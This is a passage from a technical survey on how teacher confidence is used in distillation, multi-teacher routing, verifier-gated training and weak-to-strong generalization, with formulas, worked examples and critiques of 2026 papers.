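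Almost all the training tasks were mathematics, and the others were puzzles and multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. As in AIPO, a flawed argument that happens to reach the right number still passes the checker. Sharing lets that argument reach every peer that failed the problem, instead of affecting only the model that produced it, and SGT presents it as the one example to copy. Mishra and colleagues warn that their hints can spread a shortcut that works on one problem and fails on the next. The compatibility gate doesn't protect against this, because a flawed argument in a style the learner finds natural gets the highest weight.

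## Confidence of a stronger teacher in distillation

In distillation, the student learns the teacher's probabilities directly, whereas in peer training the other model's probabilities mainly set how much each of its answers counts. At every position, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's, so a teacher that is 95% sure of a token trains the student to be 95% sure of it too. This gives the student a signal at every token, while a checker gives one mark per answer. But if the teacher is confidently wrong, the student learns to make the same mistake confidently.

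### Forward and reverse KL

The usual measure of the gap between the two models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but its value changes when the two swap places. With $\pi_T(v)$ for the teacher's probability of token $v$ and $\pi_S(v)$ for the student's, the two versions at one position are

$$\text{forward: } \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}.$$

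A student that trains on the teacher's answers raises the probability of each token the teacher wrote. This minimises the forward KL, because the average of $-\log \pi_S(v)$ over the teacher's tokens equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which the student can't change. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answers, and the trainer usually minimises the reverse KL, which averages over the student's tokens. The student then gets corrections in the situations it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.

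Suppose the teacher gives "so" and "hence" a probability of 0.49 each, and gives 0.02 to a token that starts a mistake. The table compares two students, using natural logarithms.

| Student | "So" | "Hence" | Mistake | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one wording | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Spreads evenly | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The forward KL is much lower for the student that spreads its probability evenly, because it penalises a student for giving too little probability to anything the teacher might write. That student still makes the mistake a third of the time. The reverse KL is slightly lower for the student that keeps one wording, because it penalises putting probability where the teacher puts little. Minimising the reverse KL therefore tends to concentrate the student on the teacher's most probable tokens.

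In practice, trainers minimise the reverse KL by giving each token $y_t$ that the student writes its own advantage,

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t),$$

and then updating as GRPO does. Wei, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility Matters*, note that this is an approximation, since it ignores how a token affects the text after it. The advantage is positive when the teacher finds the token more probable than the student does. The formula contains no reward, so a checker's verdict on the answer has no effect on it.

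### Why a surer teacher pulls harder

Suppose the student must next write either 540, which is right, or 729, where each number is one token. The student gives each a probability of 0.5. Two teachers prefer 729, one with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.95. The last column gives the size of the gradient on the difference between the student's scores for the two tokens.

| Teacher's probability for 729 | Advantage if the student writes 729 | Advantage if it writes 540 | Pull towards 729 |
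|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.18 | −0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | +0.64 | −2.30 | 0.74 |

The more confident teacher pushes the student toward the wrong answer about seven times as hard, mostly by penalizing it for writing 540, the correct answer. A teacher that gave 540 a probability of 0.95 would push just as hard toward the correct answer.

Wei and colleagues prove a general version of this for models in which a token's probability is proportional to $\exp(\theta \cdot \phi(v))$. The features $\phi(v)$ are a list of numbers that describes a candidate token in its context, and the head $\theta$ is a list of weights on them. Training changes only the student's head. The theorem looks at one position and compares two teachers under these assumptions:

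- The teachers have the same features, and their heads point in the same direction $u$ but have different lengths, $W_1$ and $W_2$.
- Under the student's starting probabilities, the features of the student and of the teachers average zero, have unit variance and are uncorrelated with one another within each model. Each student feature has the same positive correlation $\rho$ with the matching teacher feature.
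- The student's starting head, $\theta_0$, extends no further in the direction $u$ than $\rho$ times the shorter teacher head. In symbols, $\beta = u\cdot\theta_0 \le \rho\min(W_1, W_2)$.

Lengthening a head stretches the differences between token scores, which lowers entropy, so the teacher with the longer head is the more confident one. The student's first gradient towards teacher $i$ has length $a_i = \lVert \rho W_i u - \theta_0\rVert$, and therefore

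$$a_1^2 - a_2^2 = \rho\,(W_1 - W_2)\,\bigl[\rho\,(W_1 + W_2) - 2\beta\bigr].$$

This is positive whenever $W_1 > W_2$, so the lower-entropy teacher gives the larger gradient. The example with 540 and 729 is a special case with $\rho = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

The theorem assumes that the two teachers have the same features and heads in the same direction. Such teachers rank every token identically, so they are in effect one model at two temperatures. The theorem doesn't cover teachers that disagree about the best token, the case where the choice between them matters most.

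Wei and colleagues also conclude that the student learns faster from the more confident teacher. But in the full version of their bound, the number of steps is proportional to the remaining loss divided by the squared gradient, and a more confident teacher often leaves more loss to remove. In the example, the reverse KL starts at 0.83 for the more confident teacher and 0.02 for the other, so a larger first gradient doesn't guarantee that the student gets close to the teacher sooner.

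Correctness enters their analysis separately. If $J$ is a model's average reward and $\pi^\star$ an ideal model, then

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_S) = \bigl[J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_T)\bigr] + \bigl[J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_S)\bigr].$$

Distillation reduces the gap between student and teacher but not the gap between teacher and ideal, however strong the gradient. Wei and colleagues therefore identify a confidently wrong teacher as the obvious way a confidence-based choice can fail. They add that imitating a low-entropy teacher can make the student's answers less varied.

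### Choosing among several teachers

Developers often train separate specialists, for example in mathematics and programming, and then distil them into one student. The simplest approach assigns each prompt to the specialist in its subject. Yin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *H-OPD*, instead choose at every token and give more weight to the teacher with the lower entropy $H_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-H_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-H_j/\tau)}.$$

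The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the more confident teacher. If one teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two options and another assigns 0.5 to each, a temperature of 0.1 gives the more confident teacher 97.5% of the weight.

Yin and colleagues used the method on questions about images. One teacher sees the image, and the other is a text-only model that reads a description of it. Neither teacher was more confident throughout an answer, so choosing between them token by token could use the strengths of both. A student with 2 billion parameters averaged 48.1 on 11 benchmarks before training, 51.1 after distillation from a single vision teacher with 4 billion parameters, and 53.5 with both teachers. With a 4-billion-parameter student and 8-billion-parameter teachers, the two-teacher method led by only 0.8 points. These gains come partly from having a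 second teacher, so they don't show how much the entropy weights contribute.

Wei and colleagues compared entropy with a rule that favours the teacher whose probabilities are closest to the student's. They trained a student, Qwen3-4B, to write kernels (small programs for graphics processors), either alone or together with the solution to a maths problem. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded.

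| Method | Kernel only | Maths problem and kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 9.6 | 1.8 |
| Better of the two teachers alone | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| Entropy | 22.4 | 2.4 |
| Similarity to the student | 14.3 | 4.4 |

Entropy beat the other methods by a wide margin on kernels alone, which is the best result for choosing teachers by confidence. With another version of the loss, though, it scored 15.6, close to the similarity rule. On the combined task, it did worse than the maths teacher alone.

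Wei and colleagues explain the difference with their theory. Feature similarity matters more when the teachers are fine-tuned versions of the student, because their heads have similar lengths, while confidence matters more when the teachers are equally unlike the student. This fits the results, but one teacher, the kernel specialist Dr.Kernel-8B, took part in both tasks, so the teachers differed less between the tasks than the explanation suggests.

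### What went wrong in MOPD-Router

*MOPD-Router* (2026) is a more direct test, because it compares routing rules with the same teachers, training data and loss. The three teachers were trained from Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, one each in mathematics, programming and following instructions. The students were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Only one of the two training sets had subject labels. For the other, a separate model supplied the labels that the one-teacher-per-prompt method needs. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks.

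| Way of combining the teachers | 1.7B, unlabelled | 4B, unlabelled | 1.7B, labelled | 4B, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 34.49 | 47.88 | 35.78 | 48.16 |
| Entropy | 34.65 | 48.06 | 37.53 | 50.46 |
| One teacher per prompt, by subject | 36.33 | 48.76 | 37.52 | 50.63 |
| ExpertAlign | 38.58 | 53.76 | 40.19 | 54.58 |

On the unlabelled data, entropy weights were almost no better than equal weights. On the labelled data, they gained about 2 points and did as well as subject labels without using them, so confidence was of some use. But it never clearly beat the simple rule of using one teacher per prompt.

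The maths teacher was the most confident at about 70% of token positions, the instruction teacher at about 21% and the code teacher at about 9%. These shares were nearly the same for both students and stayed stable during training. The rule therefore largely favoured the maths teacher whatever the student was writing. Reinforcement learning tends to raise a model's confidence, so entropy partly reflects how each teacher was trained. The weights were more even than the shares of positions, with the maths teacher getting 37% of the total, probably because all three teachers were nearly certain at most positions.

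Rescaling each teacher's entropy within the batch brought the average weights to 34%, 34% and 32%, but the smaller student's score on the unlabelled data rose only from 34.65 to 34.83. Its instruction-following score recovered from 41.3 to 44.6, while its programming score fell from 48.0 to 46.4. The bias towards one teacher was therefore not the whole problem. High entropy also doesn't always mean a teacher's guidance is poor, since a teacher may be unsure where several continuations are reasonable and its guidance there can still be valuable.

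ExpertAlign, the best rule, is based on how reinforcement learning changed each teacher. For the student's 16 most probable tokens, it computes the differences in log probability between the teacher and the model the teacher started from, and between the teacher and the student. If the two lists of differences point in similar directions, the teacher's correction reflects its specialist training and gets weight in proportion to the similarity. Otherwise its weight is zero. Over three repetitions with the 4B student on labelled data, ExpertAlign beat the one-teacher method by 3.8 points on average. It doesn't check correctness either, and it needs access to the model each teacher started from.

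### The case for weighting by confidence

With a single teacher, confidence can still determine how much each token counts. The argument is that an uncertain teacher adds noise. Chen and colleagues, who found that a vision-language teacher made more errors where its entropy was higher, multiply each token's distillation loss by

$$g = \exp\left(-\frac{H}{\log |V|}\right),$$

where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. They used this while compressing models to 4-bit weights, which take much less memory. The compressed Qwen2-VL-2B scored 79.1% on ScienceQA, against 73.7% for the uncompressed original, and a compressed 7-billion LLaVA model scored 70.1%, against 66.8%.

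The student's improvement over its uncompressed original is impressive, but the gate probably accounts for little of it. The student also trained on correct answers and learned to copy the teacher's internal representation of images. The gate is also very gentle. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a teacher split evenly between two tokens gets a weight of 0.94, compared with 1 for a certain teacher. Even a teacher that spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would get 0.37.

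*Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) uses a sharper rule, weighting each token by $\exp(-\beta H)$, where $H$ is the entropy of the teacher's prediction, and rescaling the weights to average 1. With $\beta = 1$, a token on which the teacher is split evenly between two options gets half the weight of one on which it is certain. The teacher is the student itself, given feedback on its attempt (self-distillation). *I-SDPO* (2026) uses the same formula but warns that "confidence is not correctness", since down-weighting uncertain tokens can't correct a teacher that is confidently biased.

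Down-weighting uncertain tokens also has a drawback, since entropy is high wherever several wordings are equally good. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (2026) tested whether a teacher's uncertainty in self-distillation means the teacher is unreliable or just that there are several good ways to continue. Token-level uncertainty measures predicted reliability with an AUROC of at most 0.57, barely better than chance, while the token's position in the answer predicted it with an AUROC of 0.83. Giving later tokens more weight improved AIME scores by about one point.

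*When and Where to Trust the Teacher* (2026) compared a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher on 2,400 of the student's answers. Most of the large gaps between the two models occurred where the teacher was uncertain (had high entropy), so these are the positions where the teacher has the most to change. The method therefore uses high entropy only to make adjustments smaller. A checker's reward determines whether to reinforce the answer as a whole, and the gap between the models determines which tokens to adjust.

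### Long answers

In on-policy distillation, the teacher has to judge text it would not have written, and longer answers contain more of it. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, had a 1.5-billion-parameter student write the beginnings of solutions to AIME problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. As the student's part got longer, the teacher reached the right answer less often and its top token probability fell. The teacher stayed much more confident on its own text. In training runs, the student improved as the maximum answer length rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off at around 16,000 and got worse at 39,000.

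The teacher's confidence is informative here because it falls along with accuracy as the student drifts. A trainer could use it to decide how far into an answer to trust the teacher. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) applies the idea to multi-turn tasks by multiplying each turn's training signal by the teacher's average top-token probability.

Liu, Lou and colleagues explain the decline in accuracy as a collapse of the training signal, but the measured decline is stronger evidence than this theory. If the teacher gave every token the same probability, $\log \pi_T$ would be constant and the advantage would depend only on the student. But their bound on the teacher's contribution is $(\log|V|)^2 - H^2$, which for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens is 142 when the teacher is certain and still 141 at an entropy of 1, so it is almost uninformative at realistic levels of uncertainty. They also argue that the remaining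 signal reinforces the student's existing habits. With a uniform teacher, however, the reverse KL is lowest when the student is uniform too, so the signal would flatten the student's preferences.

Liu, Lou and colleagues reward the student for staying where the teacher is confident. At positions where the student is unsure, their method takes the student's most probable next tokens and measures the teacher's top probability at the position after each one. It then compares each candidate with the group average, as GRPO does with answers, and adds the result to the loss. They report an average gain of 2.57 points over ordinary on-policy distillation for a 7-billion-parameter student on six benchmarks, and a gain of 4.92 points on AIME 2026 with answers of up to 39,000 tokens. The reward doesn't check correctness, and it may favor repetitive text, which also makes the next token easy to predict.

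These results seem to conflict with the finding that later tokens deserve more weight. The reason may be that in self-distillation the teacher is the same model as the student, so the student's writing is less likely to be unfamiliar to it. If so, a weighting rule based on position would have to differ between self-distillation and distillation from a stronger teacher.

### Testing the teacher on each prompt

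When a checker is available, a trainer can directly measure whether the teacher is right. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Distill*, first examined how well the teacher's confidence could replace that check, sampling ten answers from the teacher for each of 2,400 prompts in mathematics and in programming. Confidence separated the prompts on which the teacher passed at least 70% of the time from the rest with an AUROC of 0.73 in mathematics and 0.51, about chance, in programming. On prompts the teacher solved less than half the time, its most confident answer was still wrong 61% of the time in mathematics and 84% in programming. High error rates are expected on prompts selected for being hard, but these show that picking the most confident answer doesn't make up for an unreliable teacher.

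Their method, TGOPD (Teacher-Gated On-Policy Distillation), does the following for each prompt:

1. The student writes four answers, and meanwhile the teacher writes three.
2. A checker marks all seven.
3. If at least two of the teacher's answers pass, the student trains by on-policy distillation on its four answers.
4. Otherwise the student ignores the teacher and trains with GRPO on the checker's marks, leaving out the division by the standard deviation.

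A teacher that solves a prompt with probability $R$ passes the test with probability $3R^2 - 2R^3$. That is 90% for $R = 0.8$ and 22% for $R = 0.3$, so three answers filter out most bad prompts but not all.

The extra answers slow training less than might be expected. In ordinary on-policy distillation the teacher only scores finished text, and its processors ran at 9.8% of capacity in one measured run. Testing raised that to 78.9%. In a larger run, each training step took 5.9% longer with testing.

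The teachers were specialists that Zhang, Sun and colleagues had trained with GRPO from the same starting model as the student. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and instruction following.

| Model | 4 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 45.91 | 58.74 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 54.57 | 62.44 |
| TGOPD | 56.67 | 63.53 |
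| Specialist teachers | 57.59 | 64.94 |

TGOPD beat ordinary distillation by 2.1 and 1.1 points at the two student sizes, and it did better in every subject at both. The clearest case was LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with the larger student. Ordinary distillation raised the score only from 60.0 to 60.2, while TGOPD raised it to 64.0, above the teacher's 62.7. But the best competing method, which uses reverse KL on tokens where the two models roughly agree and forward KL on the others, came within 0.2 points of TGOPD at the smaller size and 0.9 at the larger.

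Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tried skipping the prompts where the teacher failed the test. This beat ordinary distillation in all four of their comparisons, though the gain was only 0.07 points at 35 billion parameters on mathematics. Training on the checker's marks instead of skipping was better in three of the four. Too strict a test hurt performance. On one mathematics competition, requiring five passes out of five gave a score of 52.0, compared with 54.3 for ordinary distillation and 58.0 for requiring three out of five.

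### Comparing the teacher with the reward

Testing the teacher's own answers shows whether it can solve the problem, but not whether it judges the student's answers well. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam et al., 2026) addresses two ways that judgement can fail. The teacher may give low probability to a correct but unusual solution, so that distillation teaches the student to abandon it. Or the teacher may give fairly high probability to a wrong solution, which distillation then reinforces.

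Their gate compares the probability each model gives the whole answer with the answer's GRPO advantage, and keeps the answer for distillation only when the two agree.

| Answer's advantage | Teacher gives it more probability than the student | Teacher gives it less |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Distil | Drop |
| Zero or negative | Drop | Distil |

The experiments used a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student. With answers of up to about 1,000 tokens, the student's average over six benchmarks was 44.0 with ordinary reverse-KL distillation and 46.9 with the paper's method. With answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, the averages were 50.9 and 53.7, compared with 45.6 for the student before distillation. The paper's method still made the student worse at following instructions, reducing its score from 52.1 to 48.6 in the shorter setting, though ordinary distillation lowered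 the score more.

When every answer to a prompt is right, all the advantages are zero, so the gate wrongly treats the answers as failures. It then keeps only those to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student does, and distilling on them pushes the student away from correct solutions. Using the checker's raw mark instead of the advantage would avoid this.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues retested the method with their own models. It beat ordinary distillation by 1.7 points at 4 billion parameters but trailed it by 0.4 points at 35 billion. On LiveCodeBench, the larger student scored 57.0, 3 points below its starting score.

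### Consensus when there is no checker

Without a checker, a trainer can sample several answers from the teacher and see whether they agree. *GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) does this with a single model in two roles. The tutor gets a question and a document that helps answer it, while the student gets only the question. The tutor's advantage therefore comes from the document, not from size or training.

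The tutor writes eight solutions to each question. If fewer than four reach the same final answer, the method skips the question. Otherwise it keeps the solutions that reach the most common answer, discards any that refer to the document, and trains the student to reproduce the rest in full (forward-KL distillation). The student also writes its own solutions, and the tutor scores their tokens, as in on-policy distillation, but this adds only a little.

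Stein and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 551 questions. Its accuracy without the document rose from 46% to 62% on held-out questions, and from 20.2% to 35.4% on four public sets of mathematics problems, where they scored the majority vote over eight answers. Training on the final answers alone cut held-out accuracy to between 10% and 12%, so the gains depended on the reasoning in the tutor's solutions. Training on those solutions without the consensus test did worse than GATES, which Stein and colleagues attribute to solutions that implicitly depend on the document.

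The held-out set had only 50 questions, so the gain there amounts to eight more right answers. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong, because a larger model supplied them, again by consensus. All 551 training questions had already passed a stricter test than the gate, since Stein and colleagues kept only questions on which at least five of eight tutor answers agreed. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the gate would handle a set full of questions the tutor can't answer. If the tutor misreads a document the same way in most of its attempts, the wrong answer passes the gate and the student learns the full reasoning behind it.

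## Confidence of a weaker teacher

A student that perfectly copied a weaker teacher would lose abilities it already had, so weak-to-strong training helps only if the student learns which task the teacher is attempting without also learning its mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to simulate the future problem of people supervising models more capable than themselves.

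### The share of the gap recovered

Burns and colleagues fine-tune a small model on correct labels, and this teacher then labels new examples. They train a larger student on the teacher's labels. They also train a copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for what the student could reach. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

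In one experiment, an old image classifier called AlexNet labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A much better vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. Its performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels that it closed, was therefore $7.6/18.3$, or 42%. A smaller vision model reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, so it had a higher PGR, 58%, despite being less accurate.

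The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered close to none of it with the smallest teachers and more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, they recovered only about 10%.

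### Trusting the student against the label

To stop the student from copying mistakes, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss. Let $f$ be the student's probability that a proposed answer is right and $f_w$ the teacher's. Let $\hat f_t$ be 1 if $f$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise, so it is the student's own verdict with the doubt removed. The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f_t),$$

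where $\text{CE}(f,q) = -q\log f - (1-q)\log(1-f)$ is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when $f$ equals the target $q$. Because it is linear in the target, the loss is the same as training towards the single target $(1-\alpha) f_w + \alpha \hat f_t$.

Suppose the proposed answer to the traffic-light problem is 729, which is wrong. The teacher gives it a probability of 0.8, the student gives it 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary training would move the student towards 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value for the largest students, the target is $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$, so the student becomes more confident that 729 is wrong. Even if the teacher were certain of 729, the target would be only 0.25.

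Unlike peer training and distillation, which use another model's answers or probabilities to correct the student, this loss lets the student's confidence override the other model, so it needs a student that is usually right when the two disagree. If the student wrongly preferred 729, the loss would make it more confident in that answer in the same way.

With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The loss also relies on these tasks having two equally common labels, because its threshold moves so that half of each batch lies above it. This does not suit free text.

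*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a student model that learns to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If it predicts that it can, it trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on a smoothed version of the weaker teacher's label. Learning to make this prediction requires some questions with known answers.

Burns and colleagues also tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the teacher was most confident in. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. The teachers were well calibrated, so the labels that were kept must have been more accurate. But the filter also discarded at least 80% of the examples and probably favoured easy ones. In a separate chess experiment, students trained on correct answers to easy puzzles did no better on hard puzzles than untrained models.

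### When a student outgrows its teacher

The kind of mistakes a teacher makes matters as well as the number of mistakes. If a teacher gets 30% of labels wrong at random, the most common label for any type of question is still the right one, and a student with enough examples can average out the errors. But if the teacher gets every question of a certain type wrong, the student can learn that pattern as easily as it would learn the correct answers.

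Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers on top of a frozen model. When the teacher used a subset of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly, the student barely improved on it. When they instead trained the student on correct labels, randomly flipped to match the teacher's accuracy, the student did much better than its labels. In a more extreme test, they added the teacher's verdict to every prompt, followed by "What do you think?" The student then needed only to repeat the verdict, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, PGR reached only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

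In the ordinary experiments, larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less often than smaller ones. That is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting what people would say, which could make human errors easy for them to copy.

The student also needs to represent the task well already. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) explains how the two conditions can work together. Some examples contain an easy pattern that the teacher can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the student can use, and some contain both. When an example contains both, the teacher uses the easy pattern to label it correctly. The student learns from these examples that the hard pattern predicts the same label, so it can then handle examples with only the hard pattern.

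A student able to fit a weak teacher's labels perfectly can still learn the task. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) constructs a case in which this happens even though the labels are close to random guesses, provided there are many of them. But the result is for a simple mathematical model, and *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves in another framework that training on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answers, because the teacher's bias remains however many labels there are.

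Model size is an imperfect guide to which model should teach. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) reports that when data for learning representations are scarce, the simpler model can learn better representations than the larger one. It recommends assigning the teacher and student roles by the quality of the models' representations.

### How a student inherits miscalibration

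Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask what happens to the student's calibration. Let $D$ be the average forward KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's, which is what the student minimises in training. For two classes, their bound is

$$\bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{student}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{teacher}}\bigr| \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-D}}.$$

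Suppose the teacher's calibration error is 0.25 and $D$ is 0.01. The right-hand side is then 0.10, so the student's error must lie between 0.15 and 0.35. As $D$ goes to zero, the student's error approaches the teacher's.

The theorem assumes only that both models output probabilities that are above zero and add up to 1, and that the student trains to match the teacher. It assumes nothing about the questions or about which model is more accurate. However, these assumptions aren't enough to guarantee the bound. Suppose half of a set of statements are true and the teacher gives every one a probability of 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated. The student gives 0.55 to every true statement and 0.45 to every false one. Then $D$ is 0.005 and the bound allows a calibration error of at most 0.07. But every statement to which the student gives 0.55 is true, so the student's actual calibration error is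 0.45.

The bound does follow if the two models are equally accurate on each group of answers that gets the same confidence. A student that ranks answers much as its teacher does will roughly meet this condition, but one that has learned to tell right answers from wrong ones better than its teacher, which is the aim of weak-to-strong training, may not. The theorem is therefore best read as describing students that closely imitate their teachers.

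Yao and colleagues trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models to tell harmless replies from harmful ones. As the larger students made more passes through the weak labels, their accuracy and calibration error both fell towards the teacher's. GPT-2-XL became less accurate than its teacher, GPT-2-Base, which had an accuracy of 90.95%. The teachers' calibration errors, 0.042 and 0.049, were lower than the students', so the students inherited the teachers' better calibration along with their lower accuracy. The experiments didn't test a badly calibrated teacher, which is the more worrying case.

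Yao and colleagues also prove that the student's gain over the teacher is at most a constant times $\sqrt{D}$, so a student has to disagree with its teacher to outperform it. The same conclusion motivates the confidence loss.

### Trust functions

If the teacher's stated or computed confidence is a poor guide, its internal activity may be a better one. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether a weak teacher's label is right. The network's input is the teacher's last-layer hidden state at the final token of its answer, a list of numbers the teacher computes anyway.

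The teacher first answers questions with known answers, and a network learns to tell the teacher's right answers from its wrong ones. The teacher then labels questions from a different set, the network scores each label, and the student trains on the highest-scoring ones. Because each question has one label, the scores only need to separate questions the teacher gets right from those it gets wrong. They don't have to rank several answers to the same question, which is where confidence is usually least accurate.

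Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared this with keeping the same number of examples, choosing those whose labels the teacher gave the highest length-normalised probability. They trained students with supervised fine-tuning on multiple choice and chess, and with GRPO on mathematics, using the teacher's answers as the answer key. The multiple-choice scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| Task | Teacher and student | Untrained | Labels picked at random | Most confident labels | Most trusted labels | Correct labels |
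|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| Multiple choice | OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| AIME | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
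| AIME | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| AIME | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| MATH-500 | Gemma3-1B, Llama3.1-8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess | OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B | 0 | 27.0 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Chess | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

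The students were often far better than their teachers before any training. The Qwen3-0.6B teacher averaged 52.6% on the multiple-choice sets, and by the PGR formula an untrained Qwen3-14B would already have recovered 78% of the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure gains from the untrained student's score.

Filtering by the teacher's confidence barely helped on multiple choice, where it beat a random choice of labels by an average of 0.1 points over eight pairs of models. On chess it gained 2.7 points over eight pairs and once beat the trust function. But on the science questions of OpenBookQA, OLMo2-13B's score fell from 65.4% to 55.4% after it learned from OLMo2-1B's most confident labels. In the MATH-500 experiment, training on the teacher's most confident labels left Llama3.1-8B 4.4 points below its starting score, which was worse than training on labels picked at random. The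 trust function raised the same student by 5.3 points.

The multiple-choice results probably overstate the trust function's advantage. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the predictor on about 100,000 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. MMLU has only about 16,000 questions of its own, and the large training file distributed with it collects questions from older benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA. Three of the five test benchmarks come from these two, so the training data probably included many of the test questions. The predictor's AUROC was at least 0.996 on those three and between 0.69 and 0.85 on the other two, SciQ and SocialIQA.

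On SciQ and SocialIQA, the trust function's average lead over confidence filtering is 1.0 point, compared with about 3 on the rest. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cut this lead to 0.2 points with a simpler fix, putting five worked examples in the teacher's prompt before computing its confidence. The mathematics and chess results don't have this problem, and the Llama experiment, whose predictor learned from the school-level problems of GSM8K, is the strongest evidence for the trust function.

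The largest chess student scored 44.1% when trained on the trusted labels and 39.9% when trained on the same number of correct labels. Most of the gain came from the choice of puzzles, since the student still scored 43.6% when Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the chosen puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones. The trust function preferred easier puzzles, but difficulty doesn't explain the gain, because training on a random selection with the same spread of difficulty gave only 35.9%. They suggest that the chosen examples move the student's parameters in more consistent directions.

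The predictor needs correct labels for a similar task. A predictor trained on chess had an AUROC of 0.556 on multiple-choice questions, close to chance. The trainer must also decide how many labels to keep. In the multiple-choice and mathematics experiments, that number was set by counting the teacher's correct answers, which a real trainer couldn't do. Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose using a small labelled sample to find a score above which at most 10% of labels are wrong. On chess, this rule kept 16.1% of the labels and met the target. But it tested 3,000 possible cut-offs on the same sample, and after correcting for those multiple tests, none of the cut-offs was guaranteed to meet the target.

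Existing methods also helped little in another 2026 test. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four of them on a Qwen3-4B student with a half-billion-parameter teacher, and their best PGR was 0.23, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The news site Claw Times lists training on confident weak labels as one of the four. Anthropic's Claude agents then reached 0.97 after five more days, but the gain didn't carry over to a production model, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

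### Wrong drafts that help

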